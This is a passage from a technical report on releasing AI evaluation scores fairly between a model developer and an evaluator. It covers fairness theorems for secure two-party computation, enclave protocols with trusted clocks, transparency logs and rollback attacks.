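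The original protocol is fair only if the honest party accepts the last value it received when a run ends early. If the evaluator ignored such runs to avoid false verdicts, the developer could wait until the last round, when its value is certainly real, and quit then, which would bring the original problem back.

### Functions with complete fairness

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two parties can compute some interesting functions with complete fairness, which cryptographers had widely assumed to be impossible after Cleve's theorem. One example is Yao's millionaires' problem, in which two people find out who is richer without revealing their wealth.

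Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a number from 1 to 10 and want to know whether Alice's is larger. The protocol has ten rounds, and each party learns the answer in the round that matches its number. If Alice quits in round k before Bob has his answer, Bob assumes her number was k and works out the answer himself.

Suppose Alice holds 3 and Bob holds 7. Alice learns in round 3 that her number is not larger, and she quits in round 5 to keep Bob from learning the result. Bob then assumes that she holds 5, which is also not larger than 7, so he reaches the correct answer. If Alice's number were larger than Bob's, his round would have come before hers and he would already know the result. If she quits in round 2, before learning anything, Bob answers as though she held 2, which she could have submitted as her input.

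The number of rounds grows with the range of possible numbers, so the method suits small ranges. It could settle a narrow question in an evaluation. Suppose a developer holds an attested score from 0 to 100 and the evaluator wants to keep the pass mark secret. They could compare the two numbers in 101 rounds, and neither side would ever gain by quitting early. A developer who quits is treated as if the score were lower, and an evaluator who quits as if the pass mark were lower. But the developer must already have the score, and the method does not release a fresh result to both sides.

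The same method works for AND, OR and every other function on small domains whose table contains no XOR, meaning that no two rows and two columns intersect in the XOR pattern. Gordon and colleagues then found a fair protocol for a function whose table does contain one. Its rows are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the first two form an XOR.

In *Towards Characterizing Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, Asharov (2014) explains geometrically why one extra row helps. In any protocol, a party that quits at the right moment can nudge the other's output. The nudge is harmless if the party could have had the same effect in the ideal world by choosing its input differently. The probabilities that Bob outputs 1 for each of his two inputs give a point in the plane. With XOR, Alice's possible choices of input put that point on the line between (0, 1) and (1, 0), so only a cheater could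 nudge it off the line. The third row widens the line into a triangle, and small nudges from a point inside the triangle stay inside it. Asharov found that functions with this property are very common when one party has more possible inputs than the other. More than 99.999% of yes-or-no functions with 31 inputs on one side and 30 on the other have completely fair protocols.

*Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, 2015) settled the question for yes-or-no functions that have finite tables and give both parties the answer. A completely fair protocol exists for such a function if and only if some weighted sum of its table's rows, or of its columns, is all ones or all zeros, where the weights may be negative but must add up to 1. Any such sum of XOR's rows has the form (1 − w, w), whose entries add up to 1,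 so it can't be (0, 0) or (1, 1). The same is true of XOR's columns. The function with the extra row meets the condition because that row is all ones.

### Does a pass/fail evaluation qualify?

We can represent an evaluation as a table with a row for every possible model, a column for every possible question set, and a 1 wherever the model passes. A model that outputs gibberish fails every test of ability, so its row is all zeros. If the test looks for harmful answers, the same model always passes, so its row is all ones. In either case, the table seems to meet the criterion of Asharov and colleagues.

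But the theorem holds for a fixed finite table, and the number of rounds depends on the table. A one-gigabyte model is one of 2 to the power of 8 billion possible files, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a practical number of rounds at that scale. Asharov explicitly left open what happens when the tables grow with the security level.

A two-valued output is not enough for complete fairness, as the equality test on long strings shows. Complete fairness would imply two properties that Gordon and Katz proved incompatible for that function, so no efficient protocol for it can be completely fair. Adding one input that never matches anything does not seem to help. The enlarged table has a row of zeros and meets the criterion at every finite size, but the impossibility argument still appears to hold, because a random long string already matches almost nothing.

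None of these results gives a completely fair protocol for evaluations, which are not equality tests, though some kinds of evaluation may yet turn out to have one. A pass/fail evaluation can have a partially fair protocol, because its output takes only two values.

### Rational parties

Cleve's theorem concerns a cheater who will do anything to cause harm. A company usually has a more specific goal. In *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, Groce and Katz asked when self-interest alone would keep both parties in the protocol to the end.

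They assume that each party cares about who ends up with the correct output. Each party most prefers being right while the other is wrong, followed by both being right, both being wrong, and being wrong while the other is right, though the last three may tie. They also require that using a trusted party would be a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that either party would do strictly worse by deviating alone. Under this condition, they construct a protocol without a trusted party in which neither side can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating. The protocol works against parties that can only quit and against those that can lie about their inputs.

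The protocol again has a secret round, but the decoys now imitate the guess a party would make if it had to work alone. Let u be the most a party can expect from walking away with no information, a its payoff when both are right, and b its payoff when it alone is right. If the current round is the secret one with probability α, quitting yields at most αb + (1 − α)u. The party therefore stays whenever

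α < (a − u)/(b − u).

In one example, two parties compute XOR on random inputs. Each receives 1 if only it is right, 1/2 if both are right, 0 if both are wrong and −1 if only the other is right. Guessing alone is worth 1/8 on average, so a party stays as long as α is below 3/7. It is enough for each round to have a chance of just under 3/14, or about 21%, of being the secret one if the secret round has not already come. The secret round then comes after about five rounds on average, and the parties need extra rounds only to make sure that it comes. The number of rounds needed depends on the payoffs, not on a target such as 1%.

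The result depends on those payoffs. If both parties being right is worth 0 instead of 1/2, guessing alone is also worth 0, so they have no reason to compute anything together, even with a trusted party. Groce and Katz point out that Asharov, Canetti and Hazay used exactly these payoffs in an earlier impossibility result.

More importantly, Groce and Katz assume that each party does at least as well when both know the truth as when neither does, but an AI developer whose model has failed would rather nobody knew. Groce and Katz leave to future work the case where payoffs depend on the result itself.

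Their reasoning probably extends to an optimistic developer. Suppose a shared "pass" is worth 1 to the developer, a shared "fail" −1 and no result 0, and the developer expects to pass 70% of the time. Taking part is then worth 0.4 on average. If the developer sees "fail" in some round and that value is real with probability α, staying is worth about 0.4(1 − α) − α, which is positive when α is below 2/7. With enough decoys, α would be that low and the developer would continue.

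A developer who expects to pass only 30% of the time would lose 0.4 on average by taking part, so it would decline even if a perfect trusted party ran the test. No release protocol can change that. Something outside the protocol has to penalize stopping, such as a fine for aborting or a rule that an unfinished run counts as a fail. But counting unfinished runs as fails would also let a hostile evaluator who hosts the machine fail any model by switching the machine off.

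## Fair release between two enclaves with clocks

Partially fair protocols leave a small chance that only one party gets the result. Enclaves that can measure time can replace that risk with a delay. *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) shows that two parties can compute any function with a time-based form of fairness if each has an enclave with a trusted clock. They cannot compute every function fairly if the enclaves have no trusted clocks, or if only one party has an enclave with a trusted clock.

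Pass and colleagues call their guarantee Δ-fairness. If a cheater gets the result by round r, the honest party gets it by round Δ(r), where Δ is a function fixed in advance. Their protocol achieves Δ(r) = 2r, so the honest party waits at most twice as long as the cheater, counting from the start.

### Why the enclaves need clocks

Pass and colleagues remark that Cleve's theorem still holds for enclaves without clocks, and we can reconstruct how a cheater would proceed. Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin, each using an enclave, and Alice's enclave has just produced its next message for Bob. Alice holds the message back, tells her enclave that Bob has stopped, and reads the default coin that the enclave must then output. She decides whether to deliver the message only after seeing this coin, just as Cleve's cheater does.

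An enclave with a clock would release the coin only after Bob's time to reply had run out. By then Alice's message would be too late to affect what Bob does.

### Halving the delay

Applied to an evaluation, the protocol for two enclaves with clocks goes as follows.

1. The developer gives the weights to an enclave that it hosts, and the evaluator gives the questions to a second enclave that it hosts.
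2. The enclaves check each other's attestation, agree on an encryption key and exchange the secrets. Each then computes the score.
3. Neither enclave shows the score to its owner yet. Each schedules the release for 2^λ rounds after the start, where λ is a whole number chosen in advance.
4. In every round, each enclave sends the other an encrypted acknowledgement. An enclave that receives one halves its release time.
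5. After λ rounds the delay has shrunk to nothing, and both owners get the score.

The owners carry the messages between the enclaves and can drop acknowledgements but not forge them. An owner who drops an incoming acknowledgement delays only their own result. If they drop an outgoing one, they delay the other owner's result, but the other enclave then stops sending acknowledgements too. The cheating owner therefore gets at most one halving ahead, which explains the factor of two.

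Suppose a round takes one second and the initial delay is 2⁴⁰ seconds, or about 35,000 years. If both sides cooperate, they have the score within 40 seconds. Now suppose the developer blocks its enclave's acknowledgements once the evaluator's enclave has halved its delay 20 times. The developer's enclave receives one more acknowledgement and halves for the 21st time. The developer then waits 2¹⁹ seconds, about 6 days, and the evaluator waits 2²⁰ seconds, about 12 days. Stopping at other moments gives other waits:

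| Halvings by the evaluator's enclave | Developer waits | Evaluator waits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 540 years | 1,090 years |
| 10 | 17 years | 34 years |
| 15 | 194 days | 388 days |
| 20 | 6 days | 12 days |
| 25 | 4.6 hours | 9.1 hours |
| 30 | 8.5 minutes | 17 minutes |

The developer's head start always equals its own wait, so it can only get a longer lead by waiting longer. It must also make any decision to stop before it sees the score, because after that it cannot keep the score from the evaluator, whose enclave runs on a machine the developer cannot reach. The evaluator, however, must keep that machine running for the full 12 days, because an enclave loses its memory when it loses power.

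The initial delay has to be enormous because the two enclaves can't start at the same moment. At the beginning, one may hold everything it needs while the other is still waiting for a message that will never come. A cheater who stopped the protocol there could get the score alone by waiting out the delay, which is feasible if the delay is two weeks but not if it is 35,000 years.

This also lets either party block the result by stopping early. If a developer who expects to fail quits after five halvings, nobody learns the score for centuries.

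In an evaluation, the weights could stay in the developer's building. The developer's enclave could run the test alone and send the encrypted score to a small enclave at the evaluator's. The halving would begin once the second enclave confirmed that it had the score. If the developer blocked that message, its own enclave would never release the score. Pass and colleagues do not discuss this variant, but it seems to keep the guarantee, and the evaluator would need only an ordinary server instead of a rack of GPUs.

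### A coin toss with one enclave

One enclave with a clock is enough for a fair coin toss, which Cleve's theorem rules out for ordinary computers. In the protocol of Pass and colleagues, a server hosts the enclave and a client connects to it remotely. The client and the enclave set up an encrypted channel in the first two rounds. The enclave tosses the coin and sends the result to the client in round 3, then sends it to the server in round 4. If the client has received no result by the end of round 3, it tosses its own coin.

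The server can block the message, but it has to decide before it sees the coin. If it blocks the message, the client's own toss is just as fair as the one it replaces. The client can't gain by quitting either, because the server reads the coin from its own machine.

The same schedule fails for an evaluation. Suppose the developer hosts the enclave, which sends the score to the evaluator in round 3 and shows it to the developer in round 4. The developer can block the round 3 message without knowing the score and still read the score in round 4. The evaluator then has no score, and it cannot make one up the way the client made up a coin.

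The enclave could instead wait for the evaluator's receipt before showing the developer anything, but the evaluator could then keep the score and never send the receipt. Some developers might accept that risk, and the arrangement helps the evaluator because a developer who blocks the score never sees it either. But it is not fair, and adding more receipts only changes which party can exploit the last message.

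### Removing messages one at a time

Pass and colleagues use contract signing, in which two parties exchange digital signatures on the same text, to prove that one enclave is not enough in general. They start from an older argument about parties without enclaves.

Suppose a protocol exchanges the signatures fairly in n messages. The sender of the last message learns nothing by sending it, so it must already be able to produce the other party's signature. If it quits before sending that message, fairness requires that the other party can produce the sender's signature too, so the last message is unnecessary. The same reasoning removes message n − 1, then message n − 2, until none remain. The parties could then produce each other's signatures without communicating, which means they could forge them.

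If both parties have enclaves with clocks, the argument breaks down because the waits grow as messages are removed. A party that quits may have to wait for its result, and the honest party may have to wait twice as long. When the next message is removed, the party with the longer wait becomes the one that quits, and the bound on the wait doubles again. After 40 removals, a one-second wait has grown to 35,000 years. A protocol that delivers a signature after 35,000 years without any messages doesn't contradict the security of the signature scheme, which guarantees only that nobody can forge a signature in a reasonable time. The halving protocol follows the same sequence of waits in reverse.

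If only one party has an enclave, the other party's waiting happens in software on its own computer. When the program should wait 12 days, that party can set the clock forward and finish at once. If this party quits, it therefore has the result within the protocol's normal running time, say T rounds, and the enclave's owner must have it by round Δ(T). The bound returns to this level at every second message removal, so it does not keep growing. Messages can then be removed until none are left, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

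The proof relies on signatures being impossible to guess. Anyone can guess a pass/fail verdict and be right half the time, so the theorem does not settle whether a single enclave could release a bare verdict fairly. But an evaluator usually wants a score signed by the enclave that it can show to others as evidence, so it is in much the same position as a party waiting for a signature.

### The cheater's head start

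Bayreuther, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden ∆-fairness*, object that a party that quits always learns the result first. It also knows the current delay, so it can quit at the moment that suits it best.

In their example, two traders have secret forecasts based on public data. The traders want to know whether their forecasts agree, and have promised to trade only if they do. Prices are better for whoever trades first, and the market closes in round 6. Delays shrink by a factor of four in each round. In round 1, the first trader's enclave has 16 rounds left and the second's has 64. If both traders are honest, they both get the answer in round 4 and can trade.

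If the first trader withholds its acknowledgement in round 2, it still receives the second trader's, so its own delay falls to 1 in round 3 and it can trade before the close. The second trader's delay stays at 16, so it gets the answer long after the close. Had the first trader quit one round earlier, the delays would have been 4 and 64, and both would have missed the close. Bayreuther and colleagues say that quitting one round later would have let both trade. This seems inconsistent with their own numbers, which give the second trader a 4-round wait from round 3, also past the close. In either case, a trader who knows the delays can easily find a profitable moment to quit.

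An AI developer could similarly time the stop so that its copy of the score arrives before a launch and the evaluator's copy arrives after it. The developer would gain nothing from this if regulators or a contract barred the launch until both enclaves had released the score.

As a technical remedy, Bayreuther and colleagues propose hiding the delays from the owners. Each enclave draws a random initial delay, a random factor by which to divide it in each round, and a random bit. The enclaves combine the two bits into a shared coin, which decides whose numbers they use and which enclave starts one step ahead. If the honest party's enclave starts ahead, a cheater who quits only cancels that lead, and both parties get the result at the same time. A cheater therefore learns the result first with probability 1/2 instead of always, and has to guess when to quit.

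Hidden delays make a head start less likely but longer when it happens. When the cheater's enclave starts ahead, quitting puts it two steps ahead instead of one, which is why the cheating trader's delay was 16 times shorter than the other's, although the factor was only four.

The protection against well-timed quitting may also be weaker than Bayreuther and colleagues suggest. Their proposed setting should give a cheater about a 1 in 1,000 chance of quitting in the right round. They estimate that the release would take about 10 seconds over a good connection. But in that setting, the enclaves draw the factor uniformly from the whole numbers between 2 and 2,048. Most of these factors are so large that a typical run would last only about 90 to 230 rounds, and a cheater's best guess would be right about once in 100 attempts. Drawing smaller factors would bring the odds closer to the target.

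They also state that a party who aborts before the acknowledgements begin leaves the other with no output, and note that the original protocol has the same limitation.

### Which enclaves have a trustworthy clock

In the halving protocol, each enclave needs a clock that its host cannot speed up, because a cheating host could otherwise shorten its own wait. A host that slows the clock or pauses its enclave only delays its own result. The enclave has to measure elapsed time but doesn't need to know the date.

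In 2017, Pass and colleagues could cite a trusted clock in Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects one program instead of a whole virtual machine. *SvTPM* (2019) describes that clock as a timer that counted in whole seconds and came from a separate Intel service. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) treats SGX's source of time as outside the protected area. Newer SGX enclaves can read the processor's time counter directly, but the host can interrupt an enclave and change the counter before the enclave resumes.

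A TPM, a separate security chip, is not a safe substitute because an attacker can configure its clock to run up to 32.5% fast, which would raise the factor of two in the halving protocol to about 2.65. Bettinger and colleagues propose that a group of SGX enclaves compare clocks with one another and with a remote time server. Their scheme works only while fewer than half of the hosts are malicious, so a developer and an evaluator would need at least one more machine that neither controls.

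TDX and SEV-SNP, the technologies behind the evaluation pilots, are in a better position. For TDX, Intel (2025) specifies a counter that starts at zero when the host creates the enclave and then only increases. The host chooses the counter's speed at creation, and Intel's software reports that speed to the enclave. An Intel engineer told Linux developers that the host cannot change the speed later because the setting lies in protected memory (*x86/tdx*, Nakajima, 2023). If the host tampers with the underlying hardware counter, the enclave fails to resume.

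Intel's specification also includes a clock that gives the date, but it depends on input from the host, and Intel says enclaves should treat it as "untrusted and insecure". A TDX enclave can reliably release a score after 12 days, but to release one on 1 March it would need to get the date from another source.

AMD protects the clock with a feature called Secure TSC. *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*, by AMD engineer Nikunj Dadhania (2023), says it stops a malicious host from making time run backwards or advance "at a ridiculously fast rate". In Dadhania's Linux code for the feature, *x86/sev*, the enclave fetches its clock settings from the chip's security processor over an encrypted channel, and the host cannot alter them after launch. Dadhania specifies that the enclave should shut down if the host intercepts attempts to read the clock. Because Secure TSC is optional, the agreed program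 should confirm that it is on before accepting any secrets.

The feature has had at least one flaw. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-38508*, Linux calculated time from the chip's nominal frequency instead of its actual one, so timers went off too early. The fix, *x86/sev* (2025), gives the usual error as about 0.2%. That adds up to about 35 minutes over 12 days, which hardly matters when the protocol allows one side to wait twice as long as the other.

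Amazon's Nitro enclaves get their time from Amazon's hypervisor, the software that divides the physical machine among customers. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) considers this clock secure because a Nitro enclave has to trust the hypervisor anyway. It advises developers to check that the enclave uses this clock. When Trail of Bits disabled that clock, the enclave started with a date in November 1999. Two parties who rent Nitro enclaves could therefore run the halving protocol against each other, but both would have to trust Amazon.

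### A neutral host for one enclave

The halving protocol gives each party physical control of a machine that may hold the other's secrets. In the original version, the evaluator hosts an enclave containing the weights, and the developer hosts one containing the questions. A party willing to cheat on the release of a score may also be willing to open the server it hosts. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that enclaves are fragile against someone with physical access, and notes that people built the hardware to exploit this in 2025.

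The alternative is a single enclave hosted by a neutral operator. The developer and the evaluator both connect remotely, and neither can switch the machine off. The one-enclave impossibility doesn't apply, because it assumes that one of the two parties controls the enclave. The enclave computes the score and encrypts a copy for each side, and the operator forwards both. This requires neither halving nor a clock in the enclave.

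The parties need to trust the operator less than they would an ordinary referee. It sees only ciphertext, so they rely on it mainly to keep the machine running and deliver the results. It can also store the encrypted copies and resend them if a connection fails.

Pass and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement, in which several hospitals send medical records to a cloud company's enclave. Each hospital checks that the enclave has received its data correctly, then gives permission to proceed. The company then requests an encrypted output for each hospital and sends it on. The protocol keeps the records secret even if the company is corrupt, but it does not force the company to send every output.

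A host that is not actually neutral would therefore bring back the original problem, because a developer who sees a bad score could persuade the operator to drop the evaluator's copy. The operator could reduce this risk by sending the evaluator's copy first, or both copies at once, so the developer has no time to react. Neither measure helps if the operator agreed to cheat before the run. A cloud company that sells computing power to the developer, or owns a stake in the developer, may be a poor choice of host even if its hardware is excellent.

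With an honest operator, a developer can stop the evaluation only by withdrawing before the run starts, when both sides can see it. Two enclaves with clocks make more sense when the parties cannot agree on an operator, as might happen between rival governments. The parties then have to accept that either side can destroy the result by stopping early, and that a cheater may learn the score some days before the other side.

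## Certificate Transparency and confidential ledgers as evaluation records

Fair release determines who gets a score once it exists. A party may still be able to destroy a run before it produces a score, and outsiders may never hear about it. A public record of when runs start and finish cannot prevent this, but it lets anyone count the runs that never finished.

A single run could leave eight entries:

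| Entry | Who signs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Promise | Both parties | Commitments to the weights, prompts and grading rules; a hash of the code; the planned date; a deadline for publishing |
| 2. Start | The enclave | The attestation, the enclave's public key and a reference to the promise |
| 3. Inputs accepted | The enclave | Confirmation that the secrets match the commitments |
| 4, 5, 6. Heartbeats | The enclave | The time elapsed and a serial number |
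| 7. Completion | The enclave | A commitment to the result |
| 8. Release | Both parties | The result, or an acknowledgement that it arrived |

No standard prescribes this list, and a long run would need many more heartbeats. They should come at fixed intervals and omit progress information, which could reveal the likely score.

### How a hash tree exposes a deletion

The record needs a format in which nobody can quietly remove an entry, and Certificate Transparency, which was built for website security, provides one. Browsers accept a website's identity if a company called a certificate authority has signed a certificate for it, but an authority sometimes issues a certificate to the wrong party. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where a site's owner can spot one that it never requested. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards,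 issued the original design as RFC 6962 and later replaced it with RFC 9162, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling. RFC 9162 notes that the method works for any kind of data.

The log hashes each of the eight entries, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs, which gives four hashes, then two, then one. The last hash is the root, and changing any entry changes the root.

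Suppose the evaluator wants proof that the log contains entry 2, the start of the run. The log supplies an inclusion proof of three hashes, which cover entry 1, entries 3–4 and entries 5–8. The evaluator hashes entry 2 and combines the result with the first of these to get the hash for entries 1–2. Combining that with the second gives the hash for entries 1–4, and combining that with the third gives the root. If this matches the root that the log has published, the log contains entry 2. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20.

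A consistency proof shows that the log has only been appended to. Suppose the evaluator saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The log's operator supplies the hashes for entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The first two must combine into the old root, and all three into the new one. If the operator had deleted the start entry, no three hashes could pass both tests.

The log signs each root together with the time and the number of entries, and the result is called a signed tree head. It must sign a new one at regular intervals even when no entries have been added, so that readers can tell an idle log from one that has stopped working.

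When the log accepts an entry, it immediately returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time. If the entry never appears, the promise is evidence against the log. But Laurie and colleagues set no upper limit on that time. If it is a day and an evaluation takes an hour, the run could be over before its start entry appears. The enclave should therefore wait for an inclusion proof before accepting any secrets.

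### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest log can show the evaluator a tree that contains a failed run and show everyone else a tree without it. Each tree passes every test above as long as no reader sees both. An earlier draft, *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, argued that readers need not trust logs blindly, because comparing roots would expose the trick. It would, but only if someone compares them. In the final version, Laurie and colleagues tell readers to treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedy to other work.

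Independent witnesses can routinely check a log's consistency. A witness stores the last tree head it saw, requests a consistency proof for the next one, and signs the new head only if the proof is correct. This requires only hashes, not the entries themselves. Readers reject any tree head without enough witness signatures. With five witnesses and a requirement of four signatures, two conflicting histories would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

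The developer and the evaluator can protect themselves from a split view by comparing tree heads directly, but the public needs outside witnesses because both parties might prefer to hide an embarrassing run.

### Microsoft's confidential ledger

Commitments hide the weights and the questions, but anyone who reads a public log can still see that a developer is testing something and how often. A developer with an unreleased model may object to that. A confidential ledger keeps its records inside enclaves, so it can encrypt entries and still prove they are present.

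Microsoft's open-source version of a confidential ledger is the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which underlies its Azure Confidential Ledger service. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) explains how several enclaves on different machines hold copies of the same ledger. The primary enclave handles new entries and passes them to the others. It also periodically signs the root of a hash tree over the whole ledger. An entry becomes final once a majority of the machines hold both the entry and a later signature covering it, so a ledger on five machines can continue after losing two.

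The primary replies to a user before an entry is final, and a crash before then can still erase the entry. An evaluation enclave should therefore wait until the start entry is final and then fetch a receipt, which combines the signed root with an inclusion proof. Anyone can check a receipt offline, so an adjudicator would not need access to the ledger to verify that a run started.

The ledger's program controls which entries are encrypted and which stay readable. Changes to the program or to the group of members who govern it always stay readable, as do the members' signed votes. Under the default rules, a simple majority of members can approve a change. If the members are the developer, the evaluator and a neutral body, the developer and the neutral body could outvote the evaluator and install new code. The members can write different rules, and giving each side a veto over code changes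 seems sensible here.

If most of the machines fail at once, the members can rebuild the ledger from a single saved copy, which may lack the latest entries. An operator could exploit this by crashing the machines and restoring a copy that ends just before an unwelcome run. The operator could not do this secretly, because the rebuilt ledger has a new cryptographic identity and opens only after the members approve it. An evaluator who kept a receipt from the old ledger could still prove the run began. But the design assumes operators do not attack the ledger's availability, so it offers no defence against one who switches it off.

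Speed is not a concern. An evaluation might write one entry a minute, and Howard and colleagues measured about 65,000 writes and 881,000 reads per second in a test with five machines and 20-character messages.

Software errors are a more serious worry. For *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024), Howard, Kuppe and colleagues wrote a formal model of the rules for copying the ledger, had a computer search it for violations, and compared it with traces from the real code. They found six serious bugs and fixed them before any user was affected. One could have made a machine discard entries that were already final. Another could have let two machines act as primary at the same time, and took 48 hours to find on a 128-core computer. It had caused no harm because the operators happened to add and remove machines one at a time.

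This work makes the ledger more trustworthy than most, but the search covered a limited set of situations and did not examine the enclave hardware or the programs that run on top of the ledger. Parties who depend on an entry should keep their own receipts and could also have outside witnesses sign the ledger's roots.

### A common format for receipts

The IETF has been generalising Certificate Transparency under the name SCITT (supply chain integrity, transparency and trust). It published the architecture in June 2026 as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. An issuer signs a statement, and a transparency service checks it against published rules, records it and returns a receipt. If the statement is too sensitive to send, the issuer can register only a hash. The issuer can also register the same statement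 with several services, which helps when the developer and the evaluator cannot agree on one operator.

Two companion documents are almost finished. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, the standard interface for submitting statements is with the editors, and the IETF's steering group will consider the format for CCF receipts on 17 December 2026. The page also lists dozens of proposals from individuals, which have no official standing. Many are about AI agents, and one is about committing to evaluation criteria before a run.

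### The promise to proceed

Certificate Transparency also has a precedent for the first entry in the table. Before issuing a certificate, an authority can log a signed "precertificate", a binding commitment to issue the real one. The authority is as accountable for an improper precertificate as for an improper certificate, even if it never issues the certificate. Laurie and colleagues write that anyone who sees a precertificate can reasonably presume that the certificate exists.

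An evaluation promise could work similarly. Before any result exists, both parties would sign a commitment to publish either the score or a notice of failure by a certain date. Without a deadline, a silent party could always claim that the result was still on its way. If the deadline passes with neither published, readers know that a result is missing, and the party that withheld it has broken a signed promise.

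AI researchers have started building tools for declaring evaluation plans in advance. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for this. A smaller project is PRML, which its developer describes on a Manifund funding page, *PRML*. The user writes nine fields into a file before the run, hashes the file and gets a timestamp from an independent authority. The hash can also go into a public log.

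The timestamp proves that the criteria existed by a certain time but not that the run came later, as the developer acknowledges on PyPI, an index of Python software. Somebody could run the test first and then register a pass mark just below the score. An enclave can prevent this for the official run. Its attested program can reject secrets until it has verified the inclusion proof for the promise, then include the promise's hash in the start entry.

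### What missing entries reveal

Suppose the log shows two starts without a completion, followed by a pass. As before, a good model passes 95% of the time and a weak one 30%. If the developer crashed all and only the runs the model was going to fail, a weak model would produce this record with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 15%, and a good one with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.2%. The record is about 62 times as likely to come from the weak model. If both crashes were innocent, the pass favours the good model by 3.2 to 1. Readers can see from the log that two runs disappeared, but which model the record favours depends on why they did.

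Heartbeats provide a little evidence about why a run stopped. Suppose three one-hour runs all stop in their last three minutes. If crashes happen at random times, each has a 5% chance of falling in that period, and all three would do so only once in 8,000 cases. A bug in the grading code could produce the same pattern, however, so it would justify an investigation but not a verdict. A crashed enclave also looks the same in the log as one whose host blocks its messages, so assigning blame for a silence requires other evidence.

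The log also omits runs that nobody registered. Birkholz and colleagues concede that issuers can refuse to register some or all of their statements, and advise readers to reject any statement without a receipt. This rule is stronger in a two-party evaluation because the questions are secret. If the evaluator sends them only to enclaves whose start is in the log, the developer cannot rehearse on them in an unlogged run. But the developer can still practise alone on similar public questions, and a friendly evaluator could help it rehearse on the real ones.

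Readers should count all of a developer's runs on the same question set, not just the runs that share a hash of the weights. A developer can change a single number in the model and get a different hash, so each attempt would look like the first test of a new model.

### Restarting an enclave from old saved state

In a short evaluation, a restarted enclave has no saved progress, so every new attempt needs a new start entry. A week-long evaluation will probably save its progress to disk, which gives the host another way to cheat.

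Suppose the enclave asks 1,000 questions and saves an encrypted copy of its state after every 100. The host suspects from the timing that questions 601 to 700 went badly, so it cuts the power and restarts the enclave from the copy saved after question 600, which still decrypts. That copy doesn't contain the later answers, so the enclave asks those questions again, and a model whose answers vary randomly may do better. Restoring old state like this is called a rollback attack. If the program treats the restart as a continuation, the log shows only one run.

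*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) gives an example from the messaging service Signal, whose users can back up secret keys under a short PIN. An enclave stores a counter to limit wrong guesses. A dishonest cloud company could make a few guesses, crash the enclave, restore the old counter and guess again.

Security proofs can miss rollback attacks. *Trusted Execution for Private and Secure Computation* (Martinico, 2025) shows that a rollback breaks a protocol that is provably secure in Pass and colleagues' formal model of enclaves. Pass and colleagues' fairness results use the same model, so an enclave that saves its state while waiting a long time for release would need separate protection against rollback.

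One remedy is a hardware counter that can only go up. The enclave raises the counter each time it saves and writes the new value into the saved copy. When it restarts, it rejects any copy whose value is lower than the counter's. Intel's SGX used to offer such counters, but Howard and colleagues note that they are now deprecated.

Nimble, a 2023 design from Microsoft Research and several universities, replaces the counter with a ledger. An evaluation enclave would use it as follows.

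1. The enclave saves its progress on an ordinary disk and adds a hash of it to the ledger.
2. Several small enclaves, called endorsers, each hold the latest entry in memory. They have no command for going back to an earlier one.
3. After a restart, the evaluation enclave reads the saved copy and sends the endorsers a fresh random number.
4. A majority of the endorsers must sign the latest entry together with that number. The host cannot reuse an old answer, because it would contain a different number.
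5. If the saved copy does not match the latest entry, the enclave stops.

The host might instead start two enclaves from the same saved copy and keep the one that does better. Nimble makes this difficult because every new entry must include its position in the ledger, and only one of the two enclaves can fill the next position. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem with leases that control how many copies of an enclave may run.

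Angel and colleagues produced a computer-checked proof of Nimble's core protocol. Nimble handles about 3,000 writes per second with storage spread across regions, and its 30-millisecond delay would be negligible in a week-long evaluation. Nimble can stop a host from repeating questions 601 to 700, but the host can still end the evaluation at that point.

Under strict rollback protection, an accidental crash can wipe out a week of work, because the enclave rejects every older saved copy even when the newest one is corrupt. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* presents Rebound, a system that blocks unauthorised rollbacks but permits those that an agreed policy allows, and keeps them auditable. In an evaluation, the policy could require both the developer and the evaluator to sign before the enclave returns to question 600, and could require a log entry recording the rollback.

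## Results that open only after a public posting

A public log can control when the parties see the score, as well as record the run. *Fairness in an Unfair World* (Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, 2017) showed that two parties can compute anything with complete fairness if each has an enclave and both can use a public bulletin board. The computation produces only an encrypted result. To open it, a party must prove to its own enclave that a specific value, called the release token, has appeared on the board. The other party can then use the same token to open the result.

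Choudhuri and colleagues call this fair decryption. Cleve's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the parties also have the board, and a cheater cannot look at its result without posting something that the other side can read. The enclaves need no clocks, and a cheater cannot arrange the long head start that Δ-fairness allows.

The board must keep every entry available to everyone, number the entries in order, and supply a proof of posting that nobody can forge. A transparency log with inclusion proofs can do all of this.

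### Locking and opening the score

For a developer and an evaluator, the protocol goes as follows.

1. Each side starts the same program in an enclave on its own machine. The enclaves check each other's attestation and set up an encrypted channel.
2. Each side picks two random numbers, half of a key and half of the release token, and gives them to its own enclave. The enclave returns a commitment to the key half.
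3. The enclaves exchange these values. Each enclave now holds the whole key and the whole token, while each owner knows only one half of each. The enclaves give both owners the commitments and a hash of the whole token, and fix a window of entry numbers in which the token must appear on the board.
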